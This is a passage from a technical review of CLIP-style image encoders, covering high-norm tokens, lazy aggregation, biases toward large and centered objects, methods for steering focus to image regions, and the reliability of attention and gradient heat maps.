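In OpenCLIP, a single high-norm token was ten points better than an ordinary one at predicting the image's class, and only about six points worse than the summary token. It also held less information about its own patch. The error in reconstructing a patch's pixels from its token was 984 for high-norm tokens and 573 for ordinary ones. This is some of the best evidence that an image-text encoder stores information about the whole image at background positions. But ordinary tokens still predicted the class with 59% accuracy, so information about the class was spread widely across the image.

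Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, came to a different conclusion about DINOv2 using sparse autoencoders, which break a token into a few active features that people can try to interpret. Features from high-norm tokens mostly corresponded to texture and background. Switching off the five most active ones reduced the similarity between the original and altered patch representations by only 0.31%, compared with 48.17% for features from registers.

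Neither result is strong evidence against the summary account. Varma and colleagues used DINOv2's smallest model and classed the 2.37% of tokens with the largest norms as high-norm. Baxevanakis and colleagues found no distinct high-norm tokens in that model, so many of the selected tokens may have been ordinary. Switching off the five least active register features also caused nearly as large a drop, 47.05%, so its size probably had little to do with what the features represented.

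### What these tokens do in CLIP

Several groups studied CLIP itself in 2025. *DeCLIP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tracked the summary token's attention through the layers of a Base model. At layer 6, the attention was spread across the image. After layer 9, it shifted away from the main objects to a few background tokens. Patch tokens attended to the same few positions. In a photograph of a bird on a branch, for example, a patch on the bird and a patch on the branch had similar attention.

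Wang and colleagues called these background tokens proxies. They suggested that the proxies collect information from the rest of the image and pass it to the summary token. Attention maps can't confirm the second step, because they leave out the value vectors.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, tested the role of high-norm tokens by intervening in the network. In OpenCLIP's Base model, these tokens first appear after the feed-forward network of layer 6, and the summary token then begins to attend to them strongly. The researchers found fewer than ten neurons, the individual units of that feed-forward network, that were consistently very active at those positions, and called them register neurons.

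To move a high-norm token, the researchers copied each register neuron's highest activation to a position of their choice and set the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. A high-norm token then appeared at the chosen position and drew the summary token's attention. They could also arrange several of these tokens in the shape of a heart.

When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero everywhere, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%. When they moved the neurons' activity to an extra token outside the image, accuracy stayed at 71.3%. OpenCLIP therefore depends on having a token that holds this activity, but the token doesn't have to be in the background, or in the image at all. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) supports this reading because it found that even subtle changes in neighboring patches could determine which of CLIP's patch tokens became an outlier.

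The content of the tokens is less clear. In *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025) compared CLIP's high-norm tokens across positions, layers and images and found cosine similarities above 0.98. They concluded that the tokens mostly act as a bias, a nearly constant vector that offsets what all images have in common, making images easier to match with texts.

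The two findings are compatible because a nearly constant token can still vary enough to store an image summary. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.98 differ by a vector of length 0.2. If a high-norm token is five times as long as an ordinary token, the part that varies from image to image can therefore be as long as an entire ordinary token. Zhou and colleagues also found that high-norm tokens became more similar to the summary token, and less similar to ordinary patches, in deeper layers.

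In the same study, the researchers used the cosine similarity between pairs of the other patch tokens to predict whether the two patches belonged to the same class of object or surface. In the Base model, this worked best in the middle layers and became much less reliable in the two layers before the final one. Over the same layers, patch tokens became only slightly better matched to text. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the decline to high-norm tokens, because patches that all attend to the same few tokens become more alike.

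In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the high-norm tokens do more harm than good late in the network. Images in CLIP's Large model typically had two or three tokens with very large norms. When the researchers masked one, another token's norm grew to replace it, which suggests that several tokens could fill the role. In layers 9 and 10, these candidates suppress one another through attention, and the feed-forward networks magnify small differences in their norms. By layer 12, a few of them have become the high-norm tokens.

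After that point, the winners' value vectors are much smaller than average, so the winners take up a large share of the attention but contribute little. In the final layers, Lu and colleagues replaced them, and the candidates that could take over from them, with nearby ordinary tokens. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs with several captions each, the right image then ranked first for 37.5% of captions, up from 35.3%, and a correct caption ranked first for 57.7% of images, up from 56.1%. Both scores also improved on a second dataset, Flickr30k.

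If the high-norm tokens had been supplying an essential summary in the final layers, removing them should have made retrieval worse. Lu and colleagues also found that, until the last layers, a classifier could predict the image's class better from the average ordinary token than from the summary token. This suggests that much of the information reaches the summary token late and from ordinary patches. These findings are compatible with the 20% loss that Jiang and colleagues measured, because Jiang and colleagues prevented high-norm tokens from forming, while Lu and colleagues removed them near the end. The network may need these tokens in its middle layers but much less afterward.

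### Lazy aggregation

The evidence so far concerns a handful of tokens, but Shi and colleagues claim that transformers use the background as a whole to represent the image. They argue that this happens because training provides no labels for individual patches and attention links every patch to every other. Since many images contain more background than object, the easiest way to lower the loss is to spread information about the object across the background tokens and collect it from there. They call this lazy aggregation.

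They measure it with the patch score, the cosine similarity between a final patch token x and the summary token q:

S = (x · q) / (‖x‖ ‖q‖).

For a ResNet, q is the average over all positions. Dividing by the two norms keeps a token from scoring higher just because its vector is long. The second measure, Point-in-Box, uses ImageNet images with one labeled object. It is the percentage of images in which the highest-scoring patch lies inside the object's box.

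| Training | ResNet | Vision transformer | Vision transformer with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| Images only (DINO) | 71.1 | 45.3 | not given |
| Images and captions (OpenCLIP) | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 |

The transformers scored well below the ResNets under all three kinds of training. Registers removed the high-norm tokens but slightly lowered Point-in-Box, and DINO scored low despite having no high-norm tokens. Shi and colleagues conclude that high norms are a symptom of lazy aggregation rather than its cause.

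The significance of a score of 39.8 depends on the size of the boxes. If the boxes covered 40% of the average image, picking a patch at random would score about 40, and OpenCLIP's transformer would favor neither the object nor the background. The comparison with ResNets doesn't depend on this baseline, since all the encoders are scored against the same boxes.

#### Tests on label-trained transformers

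Shi and colleagues ran their main tests of the cause on vision transformers trained with ImageNet labels, not on image-text encoders. They report similar trends for other kinds of training, but the figures below come from the label-trained models.

Shi and colleagues first ran a masking test on a Base model. They ranked the patches by patch score, which measures similarity to the summary token, then covered some of them in the input image and classified the image again. Covering more than half of the patches, starting with the highest scores, did not reduce accuracy and in some cases raised it by 1.2%. Covering 70% of them, starting with the lowest scores, reduced accuracy by up to 60%. The pixels in the patches most similar to the summary token therefore mattered least to classification. Shi and colleagues infer that a summary stored at background positions can be based on evidence from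 the object.

Shi and colleagues next trained a Base transformer and a ResNet-50 with the same settings and tracked each model's accuracy and Point-in-Box score. The transformer's accuracy rose steadily, but its Point-in-Box score rose only from about 42 to 44. The ResNet's Point-in-Box score was higher throughout. They take the transformer's nearly flat score to mean that lazy aggregation begins at the start of training.

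But the curve would also be flat if the transformer never learned to place its highest score on the object or the background. If an encoder learned to use background tokens as a shortcut, its curve should start near chance and then fall below it. To tell the two apart, we would need the score of an untrained network or the average share of the image that the boxes cover.

Two further experiments changed the supposed causes of the behavior. One used larger patches, which merge small areas of background into fewer tokens and reduced the background's share of tokens by about 10%. The other used window attention, which allows a token to exchange information only with tokens in the same block, here four patches wide, so information about the object can't spread as far.

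| Label-trained model | Version | Point-in-Box | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 16-pixel patches | 44 | 62% |
| Base | 28-pixel patches | 52 | 55% |
| Small | Attention across the whole image | 50.1 | 72.3% |
| Small | Windows in layers 1, 5, 9 and 11 | 52.1 | 71.7% |
| Small | Windows in every layer | 59.8 | 63.9% |

Both changes raised Point-in-Box, as the hypothesis predicts. The window experiment is more convincing because it directly limits the spread of information and has a larger effect when more layers use windows. Larger patches also reduce the number of tokens in a 224-pixel image from 196 to 64 and make the network lose detail. The eight-point gain from larger patches is not much bigger than the six-point difference between the unmodified Small and Base models.

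The losses in accuracy make the word "lazy" questionable. Using windows in every layer lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, so some of the exchange between distant patches must help the network recognize objects. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off.

#### A repair for image-text encoders

Their proposed repair, LaSt-ViT, changes how training forms the image vector. The method gives every number in every patch token a stability score. It treats the numbers in a token as a signal, smooths the signal by weakening its high frequencies, and compares the result with the original. If x is the original number, x̂ the smoothed one and ε a small constant, the score is

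x̂ / (|x̂ − x| + ε).

For each number in the image vector, the method then averages the K patches with the highest stability scores. Shi and colleagues reason that the numbers in object tokens vary more smoothly than those in background tokens. This is questionable because the order of the numbers in a transformer's tokens is normally arbitrary. The formula also gives higher scores to large positive values, so it partly resembles max pooling.

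Whatever the reason, it works on image-text encoders. Point-in-Box rose from 39.8 to 50.1 for CLIP, still below the 53.9 of CLIP's ResNet. The score also rose from 42.7 to 55.1 for the label-trained transformer and from about 45 to 69.7 for DINO. The high-norm tokens disappeared as well.

The patch tokens also became much better at locating objects. Shi and colleagues assigned each patch to the class name with the most similar text vector and compared the resulting regions with the true outlines. On PASCAL VOC, the overlap rose from 49.0% to 75.0% for CLIP's Base model and from 17.1% to 72.4% for the Large model. In object detection on COCO, a Base model's score for categories absent from the detector's training rose from 17.5 to 33.3.

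The most informative comparison involves OpenCLIP Base models that differ only in how they pool the patches.

| Pooling during training | ImageNet accuracy | Overlap on PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 55.8% | 10.7% |
| Max pooling | 53.1% | 71.9% |
| LaSt-ViT, best patch for each number | 53.5% | 72.7% |
| LaSt-ViT, best 98 patches | 56.2% | 75.9% |
| LaSt-ViT, all 196 patches | 55.3% | 13.5% |

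When the method uses all 196 patches, it becomes a plain average and loses nearly all of the improvement in overlap. Max pooling achieves most of that improvement without any stability score. This agrees with Li and colleagues' 2022 finding that only max pooling corrected their inverted similarity maps. LaSt-ViT's advantage over max pooling is that it doesn't lower ImageNet accuracy.

These results are better evidence about image-text encoders than the window and patch-size experiments are. They show that how information is arranged in patch tokens depends heavily on pooling. They also show that an encoder can reach the same accuracy with its patch tokens aligned to objects, so accurate recognition doesn't require storing the summary in the background. They don't show whether the original encoders used the background tokens to form the image vector, because changing the pooling during training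 can change everything the network learns.

### Semantic diffusion, a rival account

In *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, Su (2026) agrees that information about the whole image spreads into patch tokens further than their local content justifies, that training rewards this as a shortcut, and that high norms are only a symptom. Su calls this process semantic diffusion but disagrees that the remedy is to keep the background out of the summary. Background patches often provide useful context, so Su aims to make the exchange between tokens more selective.

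Su's main evidence comes from measuring Point-in-Box at every layer of a DINO model. Early layers scored higher than late ones, but their patch tokens were considerably worse for segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to a class. A high Point-in-Box score therefore doesn't guarantee useful patch tokens. Adding the summary token's vector to each patch token also improved segmentation and largely made up for a decline in the last layers, which suggests that spreading global information isn't simply harmful.

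Su proposes replacing softmax with a function called entmax-1.5. Softmax gives every token at least a tiny share of the attention. For a list of scores z, entmax-1.5 gives token i the share

[max(zᵢ − τ, 0) / 2]²,

with the threshold τ chosen so that the shares add up to 1. Any token whose score is below the threshold gets exactly zero. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, whereas entmax-1.5 gives 0.83, 0.17 and 0. Tokens can still reach any part of the image, unlike with window attention, but they ignore weak matches.

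Su trained four versions of a small DINO model on ImageNet for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. Entmax-1.5 raised the segmentation score on PASCAL VOC from 42.8 to 48.8, while registers raised it to 44.3. Entmax-1.5 also raised the scores on two other segmentation datasets by 2.1 and 1.1 points, but registers slightly lowered both. ImageNet accuracy rose from 69.5% to 70.1% with entmax-1.5, so more selective attention did not cause the kind of loss that Shi and colleagues saw with windows.

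This weakens the case that spreading information across the whole image is itself the problem. But the experiment used a single small model, and Su did not repeat the training with different random seeds. The model was also trained without captions, so the experiment can't show whether selective attention would have the same effect in CLIP or SigLIP.

### Which encoders have these tokens

Baxevanakis and colleagues found that model size alone does not determine whether high-norm tokens appear, although Darcet and colleagues had associated them with large models. OpenCLIP's Base model had at least as many high-norm tokens as its much larger Huge model, and a small DeiT3 model had them too. The original DINO and the Small and Base versions of DINOv2 had none. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found bright spots in DINOv2 Large's attention maps where the tokens had normal lengths, so a bright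 spot is not proof of a high-norm token.

High-norm tokens can also play different roles in different designs. Swin and PVT are transformers that process an image at several resolutions, with fewer tokens at each stage. Baxevanakis and colleagues found high-norm tokens in both, but a classifier scored 63.5% with a PVT model's high-norm tokens and 69.3% with its ordinary ones. In a Swin model, high-norm tokens were only two points better. The idea that high-norm tokens summarize the image fits plain vision transformers, the design CLIP uses, much better than it fits Swin and PVT.

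The evidence for SigLIP is mixed. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that outlier tokens are substantially more severe in SigLIP 2 than in DINOv2. Adding one extra token did not always absorb them, so the researchers had to apply the procedure again to its own output. But *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026) describes the opposite pattern in the SigLIP encoder of LLaVA-OneVision, a chatbot that accepts images, where foreground tokens had norms of 1.8 to 2.1 and background tokens had norms of about 1.

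The two papers probably measured the tokens at different points in the network. In the chatbot study, all of CLIP's norms were between 0.98 and 1.05, whereas *Beyond Semantics* counts a CLIP token as an outlier only if its norm exceeds 60 or 100, depending on the model. A later normalization step could easily hide the differences in norm. The papers also used different versions of SigLIP, so the chatbot result does not rule out high-norm background tokens in SigLIP 2.

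The similarity maps of CLIP's ResNets are also reversed, but lazy aggregation over many layers can't account for this, because these networks have no stack of attention layers through which information about the object could spread. Bu and Gandelsman (2025) explain in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* that these networks use convolutions until the end, when a single attention layer pools all positions, starting from their average. Li and colleagues' explanations, which involve pooling and the last attention layer, apply to both ResNets and vision transformers.

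## The view that size and position decide what the encoder notices

A dog that fills half of a photograph covers far more patches than the ball beside it. On the third view, this difference alone can make the dog dominate the image vector, regardless of what captions usually mention. Objects near the middle also have an advantage over objects of the same size near the edge. If the view is right, enlarging or moving an object should change what the encoder notices, even if the caption stays the same.

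### Why the number of patches could matter

Suppose the summary token attends equally to all 196 patches of an image. An object covering 98 patches then gets 50% of the attention, and an object covering 10 patches gets about 5%. If the patches' value vectors are about equally long, the large object contributes roughly ten times as much to the sum that becomes the image vector.

Higher attention scores on the small object's patches can cancel the large object's advantage in patch count. Each small-object patch needs a weight 98/10 = 9.8 times that of a large-object patch, which under softmax takes a score advantage of ln 9.8, or about 2.3. If the other 88 patches keep their scores, each object then gets 98/(98 + 98 + 88) = 35% of the attention. Most of CLIP's attention weights are close to zero, so differences of this size between patches must be common.

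### Rendered scenes with one large object

Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) report the main test of size in *CLIP Under the Microscope*. They used 3D software to render ComCO, a dataset of about 190,000 images, each showing two to five of 72 everyday objects. In each image, one object is much larger than the others, and its position varies so that it isn't always in the middle.

For each scene, the researchers found the single-object picture whose vector was most similar to the scene's and recorded which object it showed. With four objects in a scene, an encoder that ignored size would pick the large one 25% of the time. They ran the same test on COCO photographs, using single-object pictures from another dataset, and then repeated it with the vectors of object names.

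| Encoder | ComCO scenes | COCO, matched to pictures | COCO, matched to names |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 65.2% | 43.0% | 51.5% |
| CLIP trained on LAION | 85.5% | 39.4% | 45.5% |
| SigLIP | 77.7% | 36.6% | 47.1% |

All the encoders favored the large object, but much less so in photographs. This may be because size differences are smaller in photographs or because other cues compete with size. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

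The ComCO percentages are less precise than they look. For OpenAI's CLIP, the shares for the four objects are 65.22%, 17.39%, 8.70% and 8.70%, which match 15, 4, 2 and 2 out of 23. The shares add up to 100%, so they probably leave out every scene whose closest match showed an object that wasn't there. If only 23 scenes remained, the true rate for the large object could plausibly be from 45% to 81%. That is still well above the 25% an even split would give, but the gap between 65% and 85% may not reflect a real difference between the two models.

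Retrieval also records only the best match, so the large object could be retrieved every time even if the image vector reflected it only slightly more than a small one. *Analyzing CLIP’s Performance Limitations in Multi-Object Scenarios* (2025) better shows how much information about small objects remains. It used simple classifiers to identify each object in a four-object scene from the image vector. For OpenAI's CLIP, they were right about the large object 99.9% of the time and about each small one 19–22% of the time. Guessing among the 72 objects would be right little more than 1% of the time, so the vector keeps some information about small objects.

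Part of the difference may come from having to work out which of three small objects to name. In scenes with one large and one small object, which avoid this problem, Abbasi and colleagues report 99.8% for the large object and 41.3% for the small one. They also found a strong size preference in scenes made mostly of geometric shapes, such as cubes and stars, so the preference doesn't depend on everyday objects.

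### Attention totals and area

To find the cause, Abbasi and colleagues took 8,000 scenes, each with one large and two small objects, and added up the summary token's attention to each object's patches. The large object received more attention on average. They took this to confirm their hypothesis that large objects dominate because they occupy more patches.

But the equal-attention example gives the same result, 50% against 5%, for an encoder whose attention doesn't depend on what the patches show. The paper describes a sum over each object's patches and mentions no correction for area. Suppose the large object gets 60% of the attention over 98 patches and a small one gets 12% over 10 patches. The large object has the higher total, but the average patch on the small object gets about twice as much attention. So the published totals fit the patch-count hypothesis, but they can't show whether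 the average patch on a large object gets more or less attention than the average patch on a small one.

Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, found an even stronger effect in a system without a summary token. A diffusion classifier adds noise to an image and picks the caption that best helps an image generator predict the noise. The prediction error covers the whole image, so large regions contribute more to it. On ComCO, this classifier was substantially more prone to shortcuts based on size and word order than an OpenCLIP model with the same text encoder. Adding up evidence over an area may therefore be enough to produce a size preference, even without contrastive training.

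### Large objects come early in captions

Captions could also produce a size preference. Abbasi and colleagues sampled 200,000 image-caption pairs from LAION, used a language model to extract the objects each caption named, and measured their areas in the image. The largest object usually came early in the caption. COCO captions showed the same pattern.

If captions also name large objects more reliably than small ones, information imbalance predicts a size preference too. The LAION sample covers only objects that the captions named, so it can't show how often captions leave out a large object. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train encoders on captions that consistently name the small object.

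Abbasi and colleagues used the LAION result to explain a bias in the text encoder, which favors the object that a caption names first. They think the image encoder's size preference spreads to the text encoder during training. To support this, they found that the text bias grew between 2 billion and 10 billion training examples, and that two text encoders trained without images slightly favored the object named last.

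The text bias complicates another of their tests, in which an encoder chooses between a correct caption and one that names an absent object. OpenAI's CLIP chose correctly for 99.6% of ComCO scenes when the correct caption began with the largest object and the wrong caption replaced that object. Accuracy fell to 52.2%, close to guessing, in a harder version where the correct caption ended with the largest object and, according to Fathi and colleagues, the wrong caption replaced a smaller one.

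Most of this loss in accuracy came from the text encoder, rather than from the image encoder missing the small objects. Abbasi and colleagues split each caption into captions for single objects and combined their vectors, which removed the effect of word order. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 88.6%, and SigLIP's from 72.4% to 99.1%. The image vectors hadn't changed, so they must have held enough information to distinguish most of the small objects from absent ones.

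### One object dominates in photographs

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels*, tested CLIP on COCO photographs that contain several of 80 labeled classes. For each class, they ranked the photographs by CLIP's score and computed average precision, which is 100% if every photograph containing the class ranks above all the others. CLIP's mean over the classes was 36.9%, compared with 78.5% for a fine-tuned ResNet. They estimated that CLIP should have reached 65.8%, based on how often its top choice was correct. They concluded that CLIP focuses on the most prominent object and treats the rest as context.

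Some of this dominance may come from the scoring. Chen and colleagues describe CLIP's prediction as a softmax over the class names, so raising one class's probability lowers the others'. Suppose a photograph has a cosine of 0.30 with "dog" and 0.28 with "cat." At a temperature of 0.01, "dog" gets 88% and "cat" 12%, even though the cosines are almost equal. The cat's low score is therefore a poor measure of how much of the cat is in the image vector.

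The researchers improved recognition by scoring random crops as well as the whole photograph. For each class, they kept the best score after subtracting a small penalty from the scores for crops. A ball that covers 2% of the photograph covers 8% of a crop with a quarter of its area, if the crop contains the whole ball. Cropping recovered small objects, as the size hypothesis predicts, but a crop can also remove the dominant object, which could also explain the improvement. Chen and colleagues blame both the attention-based design and training on captions, and their experiments don't separate the two.

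### Objects away from the center

ComCO varies the large object's position so that position doesn't confound the effect of size. Chew and colleagues studied position itself, using 418 photographs from the What'sUp dataset. Each shows an object on, under or beside a table or chair. They counted the 105 "on" photographs as center cases because the object's average distance from the middle of the image was 6% of the image diagonal. The average was 19% for objects under the furniture and 26–27% for objects beside it.

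The encoder had to choose among four descriptions: the object alone, the furniture alone, both together (always the right answer), or a distractor. All 17 encoders scored lower on the off-center photographs, by 17.5 to 56.0 percentage points.

These photographs differ in more than position. An object under a chair may look smaller or be partly hidden, and dishes are more common on tables than beside them. Chew and colleagues therefore built a second test, GRID, from small pictures of food, clothing and common objects. They pasted each picture onto a textured background, once in the center of a 7 × 7 grid and once in a random cell of the outer ring. The object, its size and the type of background stayed the same. The GRID figures below are for pictures one patch wide.

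| Encoder | What'sUp: center | What'sUp: off-center | GRID: center | GRID: off-center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, Base | 62.9% | 31.9% | 19.1% | 15.7% |
| OpenAI CLIP, Large | 94.2% | 76.7% | 30.5% | 26.0% |
| OpenCLIP, Base | 65.7% | 10.5% | 17.2% | 15.1% |
| OpenCLIP, Large | 87.6% | 46.0% | 35.2% | 31.4% |
| SigLIP | 97.1% | 69.6% | not given | not given |

GRID is good evidence that position matters on its own, and the accuracy gap persisted with larger pictures. But across the four CLIP models, the gap averaged 3.5 points on GRID and 36 on What'sUp. Accuracy on GRID was low everywhere, which left less room for a gap, but even as a share of center accuracy, the loss was about 14% on GRID and 47% on What'sUp. The Base OpenCLIP model also had the largest gap on What'sUp and the smallest on GRID, while OpenAI's Large model had the reverse. Much of the What'sUp gap therefore probably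 comes from something other than position.

Competition between objects is a likely explanation. A GRID image contains one object and a texture, whereas every What'sUp photograph also contains a large piece of furniture. OpenCLIP's Base model scored 10.5% on the off-center photographs, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have systematically scored a wrong answer above the right one. In one of Chew and colleagues' examples, moving a pot away from the center made CLIP score "a chair" above "a pot and a chair."

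### Does pooling lose the object?

Chew and colleagues argue that information about off-center objects reaches the patch tokens but gets lost when the summary token gathers it. They began by breaking image vectors down into concepts with a method called SpLiCE. If x is the image vector and the columns of C are text vectors for a list of words, the method finds non-negative weights w that minimize

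‖Cw − x‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights and λ sets the penalty for using many words. For a photograph of a dog on a table, "dog" had a weight of 0.034. When the dog was off-center, the word dropped out of the eight highest-weighted concepts, and Chew and colleagues describe the concept as having vanished.

That goes further than the method allows. If the word vectors were at right angles, a word whose dot product with the image vector was c would get the weight c − λ, or zero if c was below λ. With λ at 0.02, a dot product of 0.05 gives a weight of 0.03, while 0.019 gives zero. A concept can therefore disappear from the list just by becoming weaker. In the dog example, the smallest listed weight was 0.0072, so "dog" could have had a slightly smaller weight and gone unlisted.

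They also compared attention maps from the last layer. In one photograph, the summary token attended mainly to a table, while patch tokens also attended to a bottle and a wall socket. This fits the pooling explanation, as does Xiao and colleagues' earlier finding that the values in a chosen region can be matched to text. The maps are only examples, and they show where patch tokens gather information but not whether it would match the word "bottle."

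Chew and colleagues then intervened in the pooling step. They set the summary token's attention to itself to zero and rescaled its attention to the patches:

new weight of patch j = A₀ⱼ / (A₀₁ + … + A₀N),

where A₀ⱼ is the summary token's original weight on patch j. On What'sUp, this raised off-center accuracy for the four CLIP models by 8.9 points on average. OpenAI's Base model gained the most, going from 31.9% to 49.2%.

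However, this intervention can't move attention from the center to the edge, because it scales every patch weight by the same factor. If the summary token had given itself 60% of the attention, every patch weight would become 2.5 times as large, and a central patch with four times the weight of an edge patch would keep that ratio. Center accuracy also rose, from 62.9% to 76.2% for OpenAI's Base model. On GRID, the average gap hardly changed, from 3.45 to 3.43 points. The results suggest that the summary token should rely more on the patches, but they don't test whether too much weight on the center causes the bias. Reducing the weight of central patches relative to the others would test that directly.

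SigLIP is a further problem for explanations based on the summary token, because it has no such token and still had a gap of 27.5 points. Its probe might lose the same information, but Chew and colleagues analyzed only models with a summary token and left other designs to future work.

### Photographers' framing and cropping

Center bias may also come from the training images. Liang and Larson (2024), in *Centered Masking for Language-Image Pre-Training*, point out that photographers tend to place their subject near the middle and that people often crop pictures around it afterward. They trained CLIP models on images with some patches removed, either at random or in a way that favored keeping central ones. After a final round of training on whole images, ImageNet accuracy with half the patches removed was 34.2% for random removal and 35.4% when central patches were favored. With 90% removed,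 it was 22.0% and 25.8%.

Central patches are therefore more useful for learning from captions, as they must be if the framing explanation is right. But centered removal also helped on satellite images, which no photographer had framed, and it hurt on some other datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, accuracy before the final round of training was 59.4% with random removal and 51.6% with centered removal. Liang and Larson didn't measure whether either model recognized central objects better than comparable objects near the edge, so the link from framing to center bias remains a hypothesis.

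Random cropping during training could have a similar effect. If a crop keeps 80% of an image's width and its position is random, the middle is always inside it, but a point 5% from the left edge is inside only a quarter of the time. The encoder would see less of what lies near the edges, while the caption would stay the same. None of these studies varied the cropping to test this. Cropping at test time doesn't explain the What'sUp gap, since Chew and colleagues checked that every object was still visible.

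### Moving the focus

Size and position do not fully determine what an encoder notices. In 2023, Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi showed in *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* that drawing a red circle around part of an image, without moving or enlarging that part, could direct CLIP to it. They had CLIP match names such as "right ear" to places on an animal. For bird photographs, it matched 58.2% of the names correctly with red circles and 25.5% when the researchers instead cropped the image around each place.

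CLIP probably learned what the circles mean from its training data. Shtedritski and colleagues searched 6 million images from a subset of that data and found 70 with such markings (about 0.001%). Only larger models used the circles reliably. The same training seems to have had a harmful side effect. In COCO photographs, a circle around a person raised the rate at which CLIP's largest model chose labels such as "criminal" or "thief" from 29.8% to 47.9%. The researchers suspect that the training data included police footage and missing-person reports with people circled. A learned convention can therefore change what the encoder notices even when the object's size and position stay the same.

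Red marks don't always improve accuracy. Chew and colleagues drew red boxes around detected objects in What'sUp, which raised off-center accuracy by 7.7 points on average. But center accuracy fell from 70.1% to 63.2%, and off-center accuracy for OpenAI's Base model fell from 31.9% to 21.8%. On GRID, the boxes lowered accuracy in both positions and widened the gap between them from 3.5 to 4.8 points. In *FALIP*, Zhuang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that red circles reduced accuracy on 200 bird species from 54.2% to 44.2%, and on 120 dog breeds from 56.5% to 52.4%. They think the marks spoil fine details.

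Zhuang and colleagues changed the attention scores instead of the pixels. Their method, FALIP, adds a small amount to the summary token's score for each patch in a chosen region. It worked best when the largest addition was 0.2, which multiplies a patch's weight by at most e^0.2 = 1.22 before softmax rescales the weights. This is far less than the 2.3 a small object would need to get equal attention in the patch-count example. When they also steered the patch tokens toward the region, accuracy at finding a described object fell from 45.2% to 39.3%.

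Other methods train the encoder to use a mask that marks the region. *Alpha-CLIP* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2023) added the mask to the image as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue, then fine-tuned the image encoder on millions of pairs of regions and descriptions. *LAS-CLIP* (Dinh-Duc, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) left CLIP's parameters unchanged and trained a small network, with at most about 145,000 parameters, to adjust the attention scores in the last three layers. The network learned from 100,000 examples. *LAS-CLIP* compared the methods on ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines.

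| Method | Base model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Red circle | 65.4% | 73.4% |
| Plain background, with fine-tuning (MaskAdaptedCLIP) | 57.9% | 63.5% |
| FALIP | 68.2% | 74.9% |
| Alpha-CLIP | 68.9% | 77.4% |
| LAS-CLIP | 69.9% | 77.6% |

Replacing the background with a plain color lowered the Large model's accuracy by 10 points, even though the encoder had been fine-tuned for such images. FALIP, Alpha-CLIP and LAS-CLIP, which leave the pixels unchanged, all improved accuracy, while the red circle slightly lowered it. Alpha-CLIP's gain came from the mask and not just from the extra training, because accuracy was 73.4% when the mask covered the whole image. A precise outline of the object raised accuracy by only about four points, so misplaced focus seems to explain a small part of CLIP's errors on ImageNet photographs, most of which have one main object.

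A wrong mask can mislead these encoders. Dinh-Duc and colleagues enlarged or shifted the masks until they overlapped poorly with the object, and LAS-CLIP still scored about two points higher than Alpha-CLIP. Both methods got worse at a similar rate when the masks were too small.

Stronger steering also reduces accuracy on some tasks. LAS-CLIP's training penalizes moving the image vector away from CLIP's original one. In a version that adjusted four layers, removing the penalty raised accuracy at finding described objects from 57.3% to 58.2%, but lowered the Base model's ImageNet-S accuracy from 69.6% to 66.4%.

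## Whether heat maps show what the encoder uses

The evidence for background storage comes mostly from comparing patch tokens with the summary token. The evidence for size comes partly from attention totals, and the evidence for the caption view comes from output vectors. To compare the views, we need to know which heat maps show what CLIP uses when it matches an image with a text.

### Attention weights and rollout

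Raw attention maps cover only the last layer, while a method called rollout combines all the layers. Rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which represents the information each token carries over unchanged from the previous layer, and then multiplies the averaged matrices. The summary token's row in the product estimates how much information that token received from each patch.

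Neither map depends on the text, so a photograph of a dog with a ball gets the same map for "dog" and "ball." Both maps also leave out the value vectors, so moving attention between two patches with identical value vectors changes the map but not the output.

Language researchers disagreed in 2019 about whether attention weights explain predictions. Xia (2026) summarizes the debate in *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*. Jain and Wallace argued against automatically treating the weights as explanations, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights can still be informative when researchers are careful about what they claim.

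Across 80 fine-tuning runs of CLIP, Xia found that models whose attention stayed broad also kept more of their accuracy on a dataset outside the fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.90 for the two fine-tuning datasets. But the fine-tuning method affected both attention and accuracy, and none of the penalties meant to keep attention broad had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. Xia therefore treats attention as a description of the network, not as a cause of its predictions.

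### Gradient maps

Grad-CAM, an older method for image classifiers, identifies features that would raise the score if they grew. If xᵢ꜀ is feature c at patch i and s is the matching score, the method averages the gradient ∂s/∂xᵢ꜀ over all patches to get a weight w꜀ for each feature. The map value at patch i is Σ꜀ w꜀xᵢ꜀. Negative values are set to zero. In CLIP, the gradient for the final patch tokens is zero because the encoder discards them, so Zhao and colleagues applied Grad-CAM one layer earlier.

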